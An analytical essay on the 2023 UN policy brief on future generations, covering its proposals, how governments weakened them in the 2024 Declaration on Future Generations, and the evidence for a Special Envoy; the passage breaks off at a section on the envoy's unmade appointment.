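# The UN policy brief "To Think and Act for Future Generations" (2023)

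## Where the brief came from and what it argues

*To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) is a non-binding policy brief in which the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, advised governments on how the UN could take account of people not yet born. Guterres presented it on 9 March 2023 as the first of eleven briefs. These were meant to inform governments ahead of the Summit of the Future (Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt, 2023), a meeting of world leaders in New York in September 2024. The United Nations library also lists a slightly shorter version dated 7 February 2023, so some delegations may have known the contents before the launch.

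The brief contains four proposals. Guterres addressed the first two to the UN's own staff and agencies and the other two to governments.

- A Special Envoy for Future Generations would advise the UN and its members and speak up for people not yet born, without running any operations.
- The UN would make better use of foresight (the structured study of possible futures), science and data, so that officials weigh the long-term effects of major policies.
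- Governments would adopt a declaration that gathers their existing promises to future generations into one text and spells out the duties that follow.
- A permanent forum of governments under the General Assembly, with no power to take decisions, would follow up the declaration and let countries compare what they do at home.

### From an anniversary to a policy brief

In 2020 the General Assembly marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration in which governments pledged to strengthen global governance for "present and coming generations". Consultations around the anniversary had reached more than 1.5 million people in 193 countries, and according to the brief, future generations had emerged from them as a priority. Guterres responded in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming international cooperation. It proposed a declaration on future generations and a new role for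 the Trusteeship Council, the UN organ that once supervised territories on their way to independence.

Governments then discussed the report in more than 26 sessions of the General Assembly. In February and March 2022 they asked for more detail on the future generations proposals, and several delegations had reservations about the Trusteeship Council idea, which Guterres dropped. The Stimson Center's *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (2023) recounts that the Assembly's president had asked the Netherlands and Fiji to lead discussions on a declaration. Their ambassadors, Yoka Brandt and Satyendra Prasad, consulted from June to September 2022 and summarized the results in what they called an elements paper. Governments never negotiated that paper, and the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries, had objections to it.

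Guterres still relied heavily on the elements paper, citing it in 11 of the brief's 38 endnotes. One of these supports his statement that it is "now widely accepted" that the interests of future generations belong in decisions at every level. The paper is a summary by two ambassadors, which is weak evidence of wide acceptance.

### Who counts, and how many of them there will be

The brief starts by defining future generations as "all people who will come after us", which excludes everyone alive in 2023, however young. Guterres separates the two groups because young people can speak for themselves, while future generations "are not yet alive to tell us what they need or think". Young people deserve their own place at the table, he wrote, and should not have to bear the burden of arguing for everyone's descendants.

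Two months later, the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed the same definition in the United Nations' *Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023). Outside the UN, the term is used much more loosely. In *Defining Future Generations*, Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor found both scholars and policy documents surprisingly vague about where the group begins and ends; the experts they surveyed gave answers ranging from children alive now to people living centuries ahead. Even under the strict definition, the group keeps changing, because babies leave it every second by being born, as the constitutional lawyer Luísa Netto points out in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* (Pinto e Netto, 2026). That hardly matters for a policy brief, but it matters more to a court that has to decide who holds a right.

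Guterres did not always keep to his own definition of future generations. To show that climate change already affects generations unequally, he cited a finding about people who were already alive, that those born in 2020 will be four to seven times more exposed to heatwaves over their lives than those born in 1960.

Guterres also wrote that more than 10 billion people will be born before the end of the century, mostly in countries that are now low- or middle-income. The endnote to that sentence instead gives the projected world population in 2100, which is 10.4 billion. That total includes people already alive today who will live to 2100, and it leaves out anyone born after 2023 who dies before then. A neighbouring endnote gives a figure of 2.9 billion "by 2100" for future birth cohorts, from a 2001 UN report, and Guterres did not reconcile the two. The UN's yearly series of births would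 be the right evidence. The brief links to that series under a chart but gives no total from it.

The estimate of ten billion births from 2023 to 2100 is reasonable, though its footnote is wrong. It works out to an average of about 128 million births a year, and the world now has roughly 130 million. The estimate is in the right range if births stay near their present level for the rest of the century, and too high if they fall much.

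### What the present owes them

The second step in the brief's argument is that decisions made now already shape these people's lives. Guterres listed many harms, including climate change, lost species, persistent inequality, badly managed technology and threats of human extinction. Because nobody can know what people in the future will want, he proposed preserving their ability to enjoy human rights and work out their own needs. This is close to the definition of sustainable development that a UN commission gave in 1987, which was to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs.

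The brief then claims that governments have already accepted a duty to future generations. The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war, and an annex to the brief lists dozens of later treaties and declarations that mention future generations.

By one count, at least 394 General Assembly resolutions had the words "future generations" in the body of the text as of January 2023, the earliest from October 1961. This measures how often diplomats use the phrase, and it gives a passing mention in a preamble the same weight as a commitment to act.

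Guterres also wrote that "by some estimates" nearly half of all written constitutions refer to future generations. He cited a working paper, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, in which Araujo and Koessler (2021) examined every national written constitution, past and present, and found explicit references in 81 of the 196 in force in 2021. That is 41%, so "nearly half" is generous. The brief's endnote lists 80 countries, including the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution. The count also depends on the criteria used. JESC (2025), a Jesuit policy centre in Brussels, counted 15 of the 27 EU members as committed to protecting future generations, while the brief lists only 12 of the 27.

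*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarises the same two authors' findings. Until 1989, most constitutional references to future generations sat in preambles, next to words like "liberty" and "posterity". From 1990 they moved into operative articles, chiefly on the environment, and most now impose duties on the state. Many constitutions still mention future generations only in the preamble. The two authors knew of no case in which a court had enforced an explicit right belonging to future generations. Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the relevant article has some legal content but set a very high threshold for using it.

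The brief mentioned that some states were thinking of asking the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, for an opinion on climate change. The General Assembly did ask, in a question that expressly covered future generations, and the court answered on 23 July 2025. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, called the answer "fairly thin" on what states owe to future generations. According to a University of Auckland analysis, Judge Julia Sebutinde thought the court should have affirmed that states have obligations to future generations under customary law.

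All this supports the last step of Guterres's argument more than it weakens it. He complained in the brief that, despite the promises, the UN has "no dedicated mechanism" for taking future generations into account. A 2013 UN report had already suggested ways to fill that gap. Hundreds of mentions with little legal effect are what one would expect if he were right. They are also a reason to doubt that one more declaration would change much by itself. Guterres himself warned that, without a standing forum, governments risked repeating a pattern of strong rhetoric with no practical means behind it.

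### Is there really no trade-off?

Governments had asked during the consultations how to balance duties to future people against duties to those alive now. Guterres replied in the brief that there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking future needs into account, and that considering the future will leave all generations better off. A few pages later he makes the milder claim that acting for future generations "need not" come at the expense of the living. This implies only that some policies serve both groups, while the earlier claim implies that all of them do.

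His examples support the milder claim. Governments acted together to restore the ozone layer, and the world would be closer to its development goals had it invested earlier in preparing for pandemics or limiting warming. In each case, much of the benefit goes to people who are already alive. He also argued that most future people will be born in poorer countries, so spending on schools, health and women's rights there helps both the living and their descendants. This seems right, and it covers a lot of good policy. In the endnote to the general claim, he says only that it was a common point in the contributions to the consultations, and cites *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, a Blavatnik School of Government policy paper by Thomas Hale and others.

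Other cases look different. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of the national climate law because, as Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, report, it did not specify well enough how emissions would fall from 2031 onwards. The court's reasoning was that the law created disproportionate risks to people's freedom later on. That treats emission cuts as a burden to share out over time, where a lighter load this decade means a heavier one in the next. (The people who sued were young activists, so this was partly a conflict between the earlier and later lives of the same people.)

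The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a non-binding February 2023 text by legal experts, are more direct. In a passage that Pinto e Netto quotes, they say that states "must necessarily impose reasonable restrictions" on activities that undermine the rights of future generations, such as unsustainable use of natural resources. They add that the restrictions must not nullify the rights of people alive now or fall disproportionately on the disadvantaged. These conditions assume that some people will have to give something up. Pinto e Netto's examples are limits on flying and on eating meat, and who bears the burden of those limits depends largely on who flies and who eats meat.

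When people pay for a project now by consuming less, economists typically shrink its future benefits by a yearly discount rate, r. The Ramsey formula breaks this rate into parts: r = δ + η × g. Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is a further reduction simply because the benefit comes later. If g is 2%, η is 1 and δ is zero, a benefit of $100 a century from now justifies spending about $14 today. Raising δ to 1% reduces that to about $5. The dispute over δ is therefore about how much the living should give up. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, and suggests they may have neglected the reasons people have to favour those closest to them.

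The strongest evidence against the "no trade-off" claim may be in the brief itself. One endnote quotes the 1987 commission on why people today borrow from future generations without intending to repay them: "We act as we do because we can get away with it". Future people cannot vote or object. By that explanation, living people gain from neglecting them, at least for a while. This is also why an envoy to speak for future people might be useful, since self-interest would mostly be enough to protect them if everyone's interests always aligned.

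Guterres probably presented helping future generations as requiring no sacrifice today because many of the governments he had to persuade have urgent needs at home. That claim is easier for them to accept than a theory of fair sacrifice, but it leaves the brief with no guidance for cases where someone does have to give something up.

### Humphreys and the replies

Stephen Humphreys, a law professor at the London School of Economics, had argued a few months earlier that climate politics should stop treating future generations as the people to whom people today are responsible. His article, *Against future generations* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2022), examined the history of the phrase, its rhetorical use in talk of sacrifice and legacy, and how scenarios and discounting construct the future. He concluded that the phrase blurs important boundaries. Speakers who use it, he argued,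 take on a nominal duty to "an abstract unformed future" while putting aside concrete and urgent duties to people alive today.

In 2023, the EJIL printed two replies to Humphreys and his rejoinder. Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, drew on Indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that he had described only a narrow part of a more nuanced conversation, and that the language of future generations has "emancipatory power" for communities seeking justice. They accepted that this language needs to stay tied to the experience of frontline communities. In the title of the other reply, Peter Lawrence insisted that international law must respond to the "reality" of future generations.

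Guterres's brief contains a partial answer to Humphreys. He wrote that the first action on behalf of future generations must be to keep the promises already made to the living. A government that took this seriously could not use the unborn as an excuse to neglect the poor. But if governments must first do what they had already promised, it is unclear what the idea of future generations adds. The best reply is probably that some harms fall mainly on people who do not exist yet, and duties to the living do not fully cover those harms.

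The two replies do less to settle whether talk of the future draws effort away from the present. That is partly a factual question, and examples of communities using the language well show that the diversion can be avoided, but not how often it happens. Later critics have made related points. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that international environmental law treats only some humans as future generations and leaves out other species. Pinto e Netto shares Humphreys's worry about losing sight of present duties but objects more narrowly to the claim that future generations hold legal rights today. In her view, the duties that constitutions already place on states can protect future conditions without giving rights to people who do not exist. Guterres wrote mostly of interests and duties, which she could accept, but he also asked governments to commit to "preserving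 the rights of future generations", which leaves the dispute open.

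## The declaration it proposed and the one governments adopted

Near the end of the brief, Guterres listed sixteen things a declaration could contain, lettered (a) to (p), and left the drafting to governments.

In the first five, governments would gather their existing commitments in one text (a), pledge to adapt them to a new era (b), recognise the worth of future people's needs, interests and freedom of choice (c), agree on who future generations are (d), and acknowledge the existential threats and opportunities of the time (e).

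Governments would accept a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harm, whether from action or inaction (f). They would reaffirm the 1987 idea of sustainable development (g), promise to take future generations into account in national and international decisions (h), and commit to the continued existence of humanity (k). They would also list the issues where future interests most need protection (i) and set a common standard, with practical mechanisms, for "safeguarding the interests and preserving the rights of future generations" (j).

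The remaining items cover institutions and procedures. Governments would endorse a Special Envoy (l), welcome a UN network for forward-looking policy and steps towards impact assessments (m), welcome a regular report on global risks (n), set up a commission or forum (o), and agree to review later whether these measures had worked (p).

Elements (c) and (k) build on a declaration about responsibilities to future generations that the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in 1997. The principles were therefore mostly old. Developing countries had already objected to the newer part, which was the mechanisms for putting them into practice.

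### The objections of the G77 and China

In September 2022, two days before the elements paper came out, the Pakistani diplomat Muhammad Imran Khan responded to a draft on behalf of the G77 and China. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Khan (2022) complained that the draft left out most of the group's written suggestions and asked whose suggestions the two ambassadors had used instead. He found nothing in it about eradicating poverty or ending hunger. He argued that eradicating poverty, not human rights, is the indispensable condition of sustainable development.

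He also objected to the draft's ideas for new institutions, including an envoy, ombudspersons and a repurposed Trusteeship Council. He asked the ambassadors to delete the whole section because all of these needed a mandate from governments. He added that because governments had not negotiated the paper, it could not be the basis for negotiating a declaration.

The procedural complaint seems fair, and Guterres did little to address it. Khan had asked the ambassadors to avoid "planetary well-being", a term with no agreed meaning, but Guterres used it six months later in element (i). The word "poverty" appears in none of his sixteen elements.

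### From the delay to the third revision

Formal negotiations did not start for another year and a half. In March 2023, Brian Wallace, Jamaica's ambassador, replaced Satyendra Prasad of Fiji as co-facilitator (one of the two ambassadors leading the talks). He and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands held three dialogues that spring. Governments said they needed more time because they were busy preparing for a September 2023 summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Some suggested that a declaration could follow up on that summit's outcome.

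In June the co-facilitators published the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*, which recommended waiting until the next session of the General Assembly. It also set out nine guiding principles. One was a duty to preserve future generations' ability to achieve sustainable development, "including by effectively eradicating poverty", so the G77's main theme was part of the process before drafting began. The Assembly then decided that the declaration would be annexed to the Pact for the Future if governments could agree on one, according to the process page for the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*.

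The co-facilitators released the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* on 26 March 2024. Delegations gave it a first reading on 14 and 17 May, according to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN talks. Three revisions followed, on 31 May, 2 July and 13 August.

Several changes match what Khan had asked for in 2022, though the G77 may not have been responsible for all of them. Rev.1 acknowledged the "primary role and responsibility of governments". Under Rev.2, the UN would help states carry out the declaration only "upon their request". Rev.3 added the right to development and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which rich countries are expected to do more about climate change. Other requests were not met, including one for language against unilateral economic measures that hold back developing countries.

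The declaration kept the phrase "climate justice" but dropped most of the commitment attached to it. In the zero draft, governments would "guarantee" climate justice. In Rev.1 they noted the importance of the concept, and from Rev.2 onwards they noted its importance "for some".

### August and September 2024

Brandt and Wallace (2024) sent out Rev.3 on 13 August under a silence procedure, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before 4 p.m. on 16 August. Several delegations objected. *The UN Silence Has Been Broken!* (Roguski, 2024) reproduces a follow-up letter in which the co-facilitators listed the disputed passages without naming the delegations. The list included twenty numbered paragraphs, among them ten of the thirteen commitments, and the opening of the guiding principles. One of the twenty paragraphs only reaffirmed the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration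 of Human Rights and states' existing legal obligations.

Nobody disputed the paragraphs that defined future generations, said that present generations should act responsibly towards them, or set out arrangements for follow-up. In *Broken Silence*, Surasky (2024) concluded that the obstacles were older disagreements that had little to do with future generations. The disputed paragraphs support this conclusion, since they cover human rights, nuclear weapons, migration, the principle of differentiated responsibilities that usually accompanies climate finance, and the return of cultural property. But the co-facilitators had already softened the clause on the envoy, which probably removed one of the few disputes that was about future generations.

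On 9 September the co-facilitators circulated another text and admitted that several paragraphs still lacked consensus, IISD reported. The Assembly's outgoing president passed the text to his successor, Philémon Yang, to finish. One delegation still had concerns about paragraphs 15 and 22, and another about paragraphs 25 and 32, according to the co-facilitators' letter quoted in *Declaration on Future Generations* (Surasky, 2024).

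Governments changed all four disputed paragraphs in the final text. They added a reference to "family-oriented policies" to paragraph 15, on families, and removed the mention of a world without nuclear weapons from paragraph 22. In paragraph 25, they replaced a promise of "remedying past tragedies" with one of "taking effective measures to remedy" them. In paragraph 32, they dropped a promise to expand legal routes for migration and promised only to enhance and diversify them.

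Yang circulated the Pact and its annexes by letter on 20 September (United Nations, 2024). Two days later, at the opening of the Summit, Russia proposed an amendment, co-sponsored by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Russia complained of a lack of transparency and a breach of the sovereign equality of states, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The amendment would have added language against intervening in matters of national sovereignty. It would also have stressed that governments take the decisions, which the United Nations (2024) said would in effect have played down the role of civil society and business.

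Guterres had three speeches ready because the outcome was uncertain, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. The motion passed 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, and governments then adopted the Pact and both annexes by consensus. Russia's deputy foreign minister said his country was distancing itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Global Digital Compact. The statement quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency, did not mention the Declaration on Future Generations.

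### From rights to "needs and interests"

Guterres usually wrote in the brief that people today should preserve future people's "ability to effectively enjoy all human rights", with element (j) the exception. This wording does not require anyone to hold rights before birth. Future people will have rights once they exist, and the duty now is to avoid destroying the conditions they will need to use them.

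The zero draft went further than his usual formula. It guaranteed "the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity" and their rights to the highest standard of health. It also proposed partnerships that would "respect, protect and fulfill the needs, interests and rights of future generations", which borrows the standard description of states' duties to people who hold human rights.

The references to future generations' rights disappeared one at a time. The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* changed the rights to thrive to an "ability" to thrive, and its partnerships were to fulfil only "needs and interests". The *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* changed the ability to an "opportunity" but kept future generations' right to health. The *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* kept a right to health but no longer specified whose it was, and future generations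 now appeared only among those whose well-being it would promote. The final *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) kept that wording, and it uses the phrase "needs and interests" eleven times without ever using "rights of future generations".

A similar change has had less attention. In the zero draft and Rev.1, governments reaffirmed their "obligations" to future generations. From Rev.2 onwards, this became a "pledge".

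Suppose a government is deciding whether to let farmers drain an aquifer that will run dry in eighty years. If the people living there then have a right to water, the government owes them something, and a good harvest today does not by itself justify draining the aquifer. If they have an interest in water, the government should weigh that interest but can still allow the draining. Guterres's formula falls somewhere between the two, because the test is whether people will still be able to enjoy their right to water. He argued in the brief that human rights provide "clear benchmarks" for decisions made on future people's behalf. "Needs and interests" has no such benchmarks, so each government can decide what they include.

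That seems a loss, even for readers who agree with Pinto e Netto that people who do not exist cannot hold rights. The brief's main formula would have met her objection and kept the benchmark. The issues paper of June 2023 had even used a version of that formula, but governments adopted neither it nor the contested claim that future people hold rights.

The reasons for the changes in wording are only partly on record. *Back to the Future?*, a legal analysis written soon after the Summit, reports that a number of authoritarian governments, with support from the G77, wanted the focus on sustainable development rather than human rights, while several Western states, particularly in the EU, pressed for more human rights language. This fits Khan's ordering of poverty before rights. It explains the general pressure on human rights language, but not who asked for which deletion or whether doubts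 about the rights of the unborn played any part.

The same analysis criticizes the result but finds it consistent with current law. Most treaties that refer to future generations do so in preambles or in aspirational terms. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a 2024 case about weak climate policy, the European Court of Human Rights based its ruling against Switzerland on the state's duties, not on any rights of future generations. But Surya Deva, the UN's independent expert on the right to development, had urged governments to speak of rights rather than needs or interests.

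### What governments kept

The adopted Declaration has a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. Set against the brief's main elements, it looks like this.

| Element in the brief | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One text gathering existing commitments (a) | Names a handful, including the Charter and the 1992 Rio Declaration | Weakened |
| Needs, interests and freedom of choice (c) | Needs and interests only | Weakened |
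| Future generations are people not yet born (d) | "all those generations that do not yet exist" | Kept |
| Duty to protect them from foreseeable harm (f) | A resolve to act "with responsibility" | Weakened |
| Taking them into account in decisions (h) | Coordinated policies that safeguard their needs and interests | Kept |
| Preserving their rights (j) | No reference | Dropped |
| Continued existence of humanity (k) | No commitment | Dropped |
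| Special Envoy (l) | Governments "take note" of the proposal | Weakened |
| Impact assessments (m) | Governments will promote their use | Kept |
| Regular global risks report (n) | No reference | Dropped |
| Commission or forum (o) | A single high-level meeting, planned for 2028 | Dropped |
| Later review (p) | The same meeting, with a report from the Secretary-General | Kept |

Governments mostly kept the proposed elements that let them decide how much to do. The clearest gain is the definition of "future generations", because the term is used so loosely elsewhere.

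### What a non-binding declaration can do

The Declaration is part of a General Assembly resolution, and nobody can sue a government for ignoring it. But governments agreed to it, which they had not done with the brief. Khan had complained in 2022 that *Our Common Agenda*, as a set of recommendations from the Secretary-General, could not have the same status as texts that states had negotiated. Because states did negotiate the Declaration, a diplomat who wants the next resolution to mention future generations can copy wording that every delegation has accepted, and a campaigner can ask a minister what the ministry has done about the impact assessments that the head of government promised to promote.

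The Declaration may also matter to lawyers, though more slowly. Texts like this can help show what states believe they owe, and judges sometimes use agreed principles to interpret binding rules. But its wording limits these uses, because a pledge to safeguard interests is poor evidence that states accept an obligation. *Back to the Future?* warns that repeating aspirations without legal conviction could weaken the multilateral system. It also suggests that national law on future generations may soon go further than the Declaration.

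In its climate opinion of July 2025, for example, the International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations as one of the principles that guide the interpretation of states' existing climate obligations. It said that states should have due regard for the interests of future generations when they carry out those obligations. This mainly helps litigants who already have a rule to rely on. The brief had no obvious influence on the opinion, since Vanuatu had begun its campaign for the case in 2022, the year before the brief was published.

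The European Commission presented its Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 as a contribution to the Pact for the Future. The Pact has at least given one large institution a framework to which it can attach its own policy. But the Commission might have written much the same strategy without the Pact, and citing the Pact is no evidence that the brief had any influence.

### Commitments that serve the living anyway

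Surasky's main criticism of the Declaration, made while governments were still negotiating it, is that its commitments are too general to have a clear connection to future generations. Keeping them would also benefit people alive now, and nothing in them is specific to future generations, though a reader can always infer a connection.

Only four of the thirteen commitments in the adopted text mention future generations: those on poverty, population change, education and health. The other nine, on subjects such as gender equality, Indigenous peoples and migration, could appear unchanged in almost any UN document. A government that cared only about its living citizens would have good reason to keep most of the thirteen.

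The co-facilitators saw this overlap as an advantage. Their issues paper argued, much as Guterres had in the brief, that longer-term thinking leads to results that "benefit present and future generations". In *The Declaration on Future Generations is an absolute novelty*, an interview with the UN information centre UNRIC, Brandt said this was the first time so many countries had committed, at the highest political level, to take future generations' interests into account in their decisions. She was also proud that the text was short and that everyone had limited themselves to agreeing new commitments.

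Brandt is more convincing about the level of the commitment than about its newness. Universal health coverage, good schools and an end to extreme poverty were already in the 2030 development goals. Surasky applied his criticism to the actions too, but it is less convincing there. Impact assessments that look decades ahead, and coordination between ministries on policies for future generations, would change how officials work, which another promise of good schools would not. Since 2022, Brandt said, officials in the Netherlands have had to check new laws for effects "here and now", in the future and in other countries. This shows that the actions are feasible, but it began two years before the Declaration, so it doesn't show whether the Declaration will persuade other governments to take them.

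## The envoy and the permanent forum

Guterres wrote in the brief that declarations work best when they come with practical means of carrying them out. The envoy and the forum were to supply those means.

### How the two were meant to work together

In the United Nations brief, the envoy has five functions:

- Represent the interests of future generations across the UN and, "as appropriate", in talks between governments.
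- Advise governments and UN agencies on how policies they are considering would affect later generations.
- Help the national and local bodies that already do this work share what they have learned.
- Act as a contact point for governments that ask for help with long-term policy, and direct training and support to them.
- Help the UN itself use foresight, with the UN Futures Lab and scientific advisers to draw on.

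The envoy could also report every year to the General Assembly, the forum or both. Guterres recommended that the forum be a commission on future generations, which the Assembly would create as a subsidiary organ. The commission would receive the envoy's assessments and discuss how to apply the declaration's principles, but it would not make decisions. Governments would use it to share experience with each other and with local authorities, companies, campaigners and young people.

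Suppose a UN agency is planning a housing programme for coastal cities. The envoy's staff might estimate how the programme would affect people living there in 2080. The commission would then discuss it, a government that had tried something similar might describe how it went, and the members might offer guidance. The agency could ignore both the estimate and the guidance, because the envoy and the commission would have influence only through publicity, expertise and persuasion.

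*A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* (Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva, 2024) proposed a slightly stronger role for the envoy, who would publish regular reviews of how governments were carrying out the declaration and report where important UN decisions neglected future generations. The forum would turn those reviews into a regular cycle of action, reporting and learning. The two proposals belong together because no group of governments would have to discuss the envoy's reports if there were no forum, and the forum would need the envoy to work on its business between meetings.

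### Two earlier attempts

At the 2012 Rio conference on sustainable development, governments had already asked for a report on the needs of future generations. The United Nations published it in August 2013 as *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*. Its options included a high commissioner or special envoy, a standing item on the agenda of the UN's main forum on sustainable development, and better coordination among UN agencies.

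Of the three options, only the coordination made progress, according to an endnote in the brief. It was also the only one that UN officials could largely carry out themselves. According to the endnotes, earlier proposals for an envoy had included "monitoring, early warning and review". Guterres left these out of his five functions, probably because governments dislike being monitored.

Guterres's first idea for a forum, in *Our Common Agenda*, was to give a new purpose to the Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six principal organs, which has had no work since 1994. Hale and colleagues call this perhaps the weightiest form a forum could take, and they still listed it as an option a year after Guterres had dropped it. But the UN Charter sets out the Council's job, so changing it would have required a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify.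 The General Assembly, by contrast, can create a commission with an ordinary resolution.

Guterres wrote in the brief that the general idea of a forum had gained "considerable traction" during the consultations on *Our Common Agenda*. The endnote cites three documents from the General Assembly's 1995–96 session, which are too old to be evidence of governments' views in 2022.

### Is there "ample evidence" for an envoy?

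Guterres also wrote of "ample evidence" that advocates for the future help people reach more sustainable decisions. In an endnote, he wrote that studies tend to show this and cited one.

Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) recruited 104 undergraduates at a Japanese university for that study, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, and analysed the choices of 97. Each student took a place in a queue and chose between a larger and a smaller payment. In one version, the first person can take 3,600 tokens or 2,700. Taking 3,600 permanently reduces both options by 900 for those who follow, while taking 2,700 leaves them unchanged. If the first four people all take the larger payment, nothing is left for the fifth.

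Each student made this choice in 36 situations without knowing which one was real. The researchers randomly assigned some students to first imagine being the next person in the queue and say what they would want the current person to do. These students then chose the sustainable option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the others.

The result is less certain than the very small p-value reported by Shahen and colleagues suggests, because their test treats all 3,492 choices as independent, although each student made 36 of them. When they compared students instead of choices, the p-value was 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a regression that allows for repeated choices, the effect is about 16 percentage points and clearly significant. That model also adjusts for how generous the students were in a separate test, where the group with the extra step scored lower. But the students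 took the generosity test after the game, so the extra step could have affected their scores. The exercise probably worked on these students, but a sample of 97 is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

The experiment had no advocate, which is a bigger problem for the brief. Each student played alone and did the imagining herself. The experiment therefore supports asking decision makers to do a similar exercise, which is a different policy from hiring someone to argue with them.

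*Negotiating with the Future*, an earlier experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, would have been a much better study for Guterres to cite. Groups of three discussed a similar choice for ten minutes, and in some groups one member played a representative of future people. Those groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without a representative. However, Shahen and colleagues, whose study is the only one the brief cites, mention that the same method did not work with the general public in Bangladesh. That is evidence against the claim the brief cites their study to support.

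### Later experiments, and what a game can show

Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, describe the Bangladeshi result differently, as a significant effect in rural areas and little effect in cities. Their own online experiment in Taiwan had 950 valid responses. Half the participants answered questions that led them to imagine the lives of future people. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11%, though nobody had to pay the tax they chose. Kuo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the same kind of exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

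Two larger projects lend some support to the general idea, though neither repeats the 2021 experiment. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, in which participants managed a shared resource more sustainably when they knew a later generation depended on it. Moderate payments alone did not have that effect. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* is less encouraging for the UN. Across two studies with more than 3,000 participants, people made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfish choices when the benefits would go to outsiders. The second study defined the groups by nationality, using Japan and China. Most future people will be born in poorer countries, so an envoy would often be asking delegates from rich countries to make sacrifices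 for foreigners.

When researchers assign people at random in games like these and one group chooses differently, the prompt is the likely reason. But the results are a much less reliable guide to what an official in New York would achieve. A student in a game decides for herself, with a few dollars at stake, and knows exactly how much her choice costs the next person. Diplomats follow instructions from their capitals, and experts disagree about what a policy will do in fifty years. In the Kamijo experiment, the representative was also one of only three people in the room and helped make the choice. The envoy would have no vote and would be heard alongside 193 governments. The brief therefore had little evidence that an envoy would succeed, although these differences don't show that one would fail.

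### Wales, Hungary and Israel

National bodies should be a better guide because they have dealt with actual ministers and budgets. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to pursue sustainable development, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them, oversees the law and holds decision makers to account. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, discussed the record in an interview for the United Nations University's *Meeting the Needs of Future Generations, Part 2*, published on 1 December 2026. In its summary, the university calls the law's results after eleven years "mixed". That verdict is unlikely to be too harsh, since Walker chairs the international network of such bodies and wants more of them.

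The brief notes that Hungary's ombudsman for future generations has special powers under the constitution and the ombudsman law. It does not mention that the office began in 2008 as a separate parliamentary commissioner and lost rank in 2012, when it became a deputy post under the general human rights ombudsman.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from ministries and, in practice, slow bills down by asking for time to comment on them. His term ended in 2006 and parliament never replaced him. The brief still lists Israel among the countries with such institutions.

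Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an office is less likely to last if it can obstruct the government. Walker said that many such institutions are now under threat, and that cross-party support, public recognition and a focus on solutions help them survive. The UN envoy would have been weaker than all three, with no law to enforce and no right to delay anything. That might have made the post easier to keep but less valuable. WFM Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, which supports the idea of an envoy, argues that governments that dislike oversight will resist giving the envoy real authority, and that an envoy without authority could become merely symbolic.

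### From "I intend to appoint" to "take note of"

In March 2023 Guterres wrote, "I intend to appoint a Special Envoy". Hale and colleagues explain that the Secretary-General can make this appointment on his own authority, although they wanted governments to welcome the decision and fund it. Guterres had hoped that governments would endorse the appointment. An earlier draft used the verb "encourage", but the final text used "take note of", which neither supports nor forbids the appointment.

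The proposal for a forum fared worse than the one for an envoy. Guterres had described options ranging from a new standing body to a recurring agenda item in an existing one. Governments agreed to less than any of these, a single review meeting in 2028 at the start of the General Assembly's 83rd session. There is no body to receive an envoy's assessments before then, and governments have not committed to meeting again afterwards.

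One meeting can still do some good. Ministries tend to look for something to report as a deadline approaches, and the European Commission has timed the progress report on its own fairness strategy for early 2028 to inform the review. But a country that has done nothing by then can still send a minister to give a speech.

### The appointment that did not happen

Soon after the Summit, the appointment looked certain. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to name the envoy "in the coming weeks" (Tilbury, *Future Generations in Global Governance*, 2026). By 5 November the Stimson Center had published *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), which took the announcement as a sign that the UN was moving fast.

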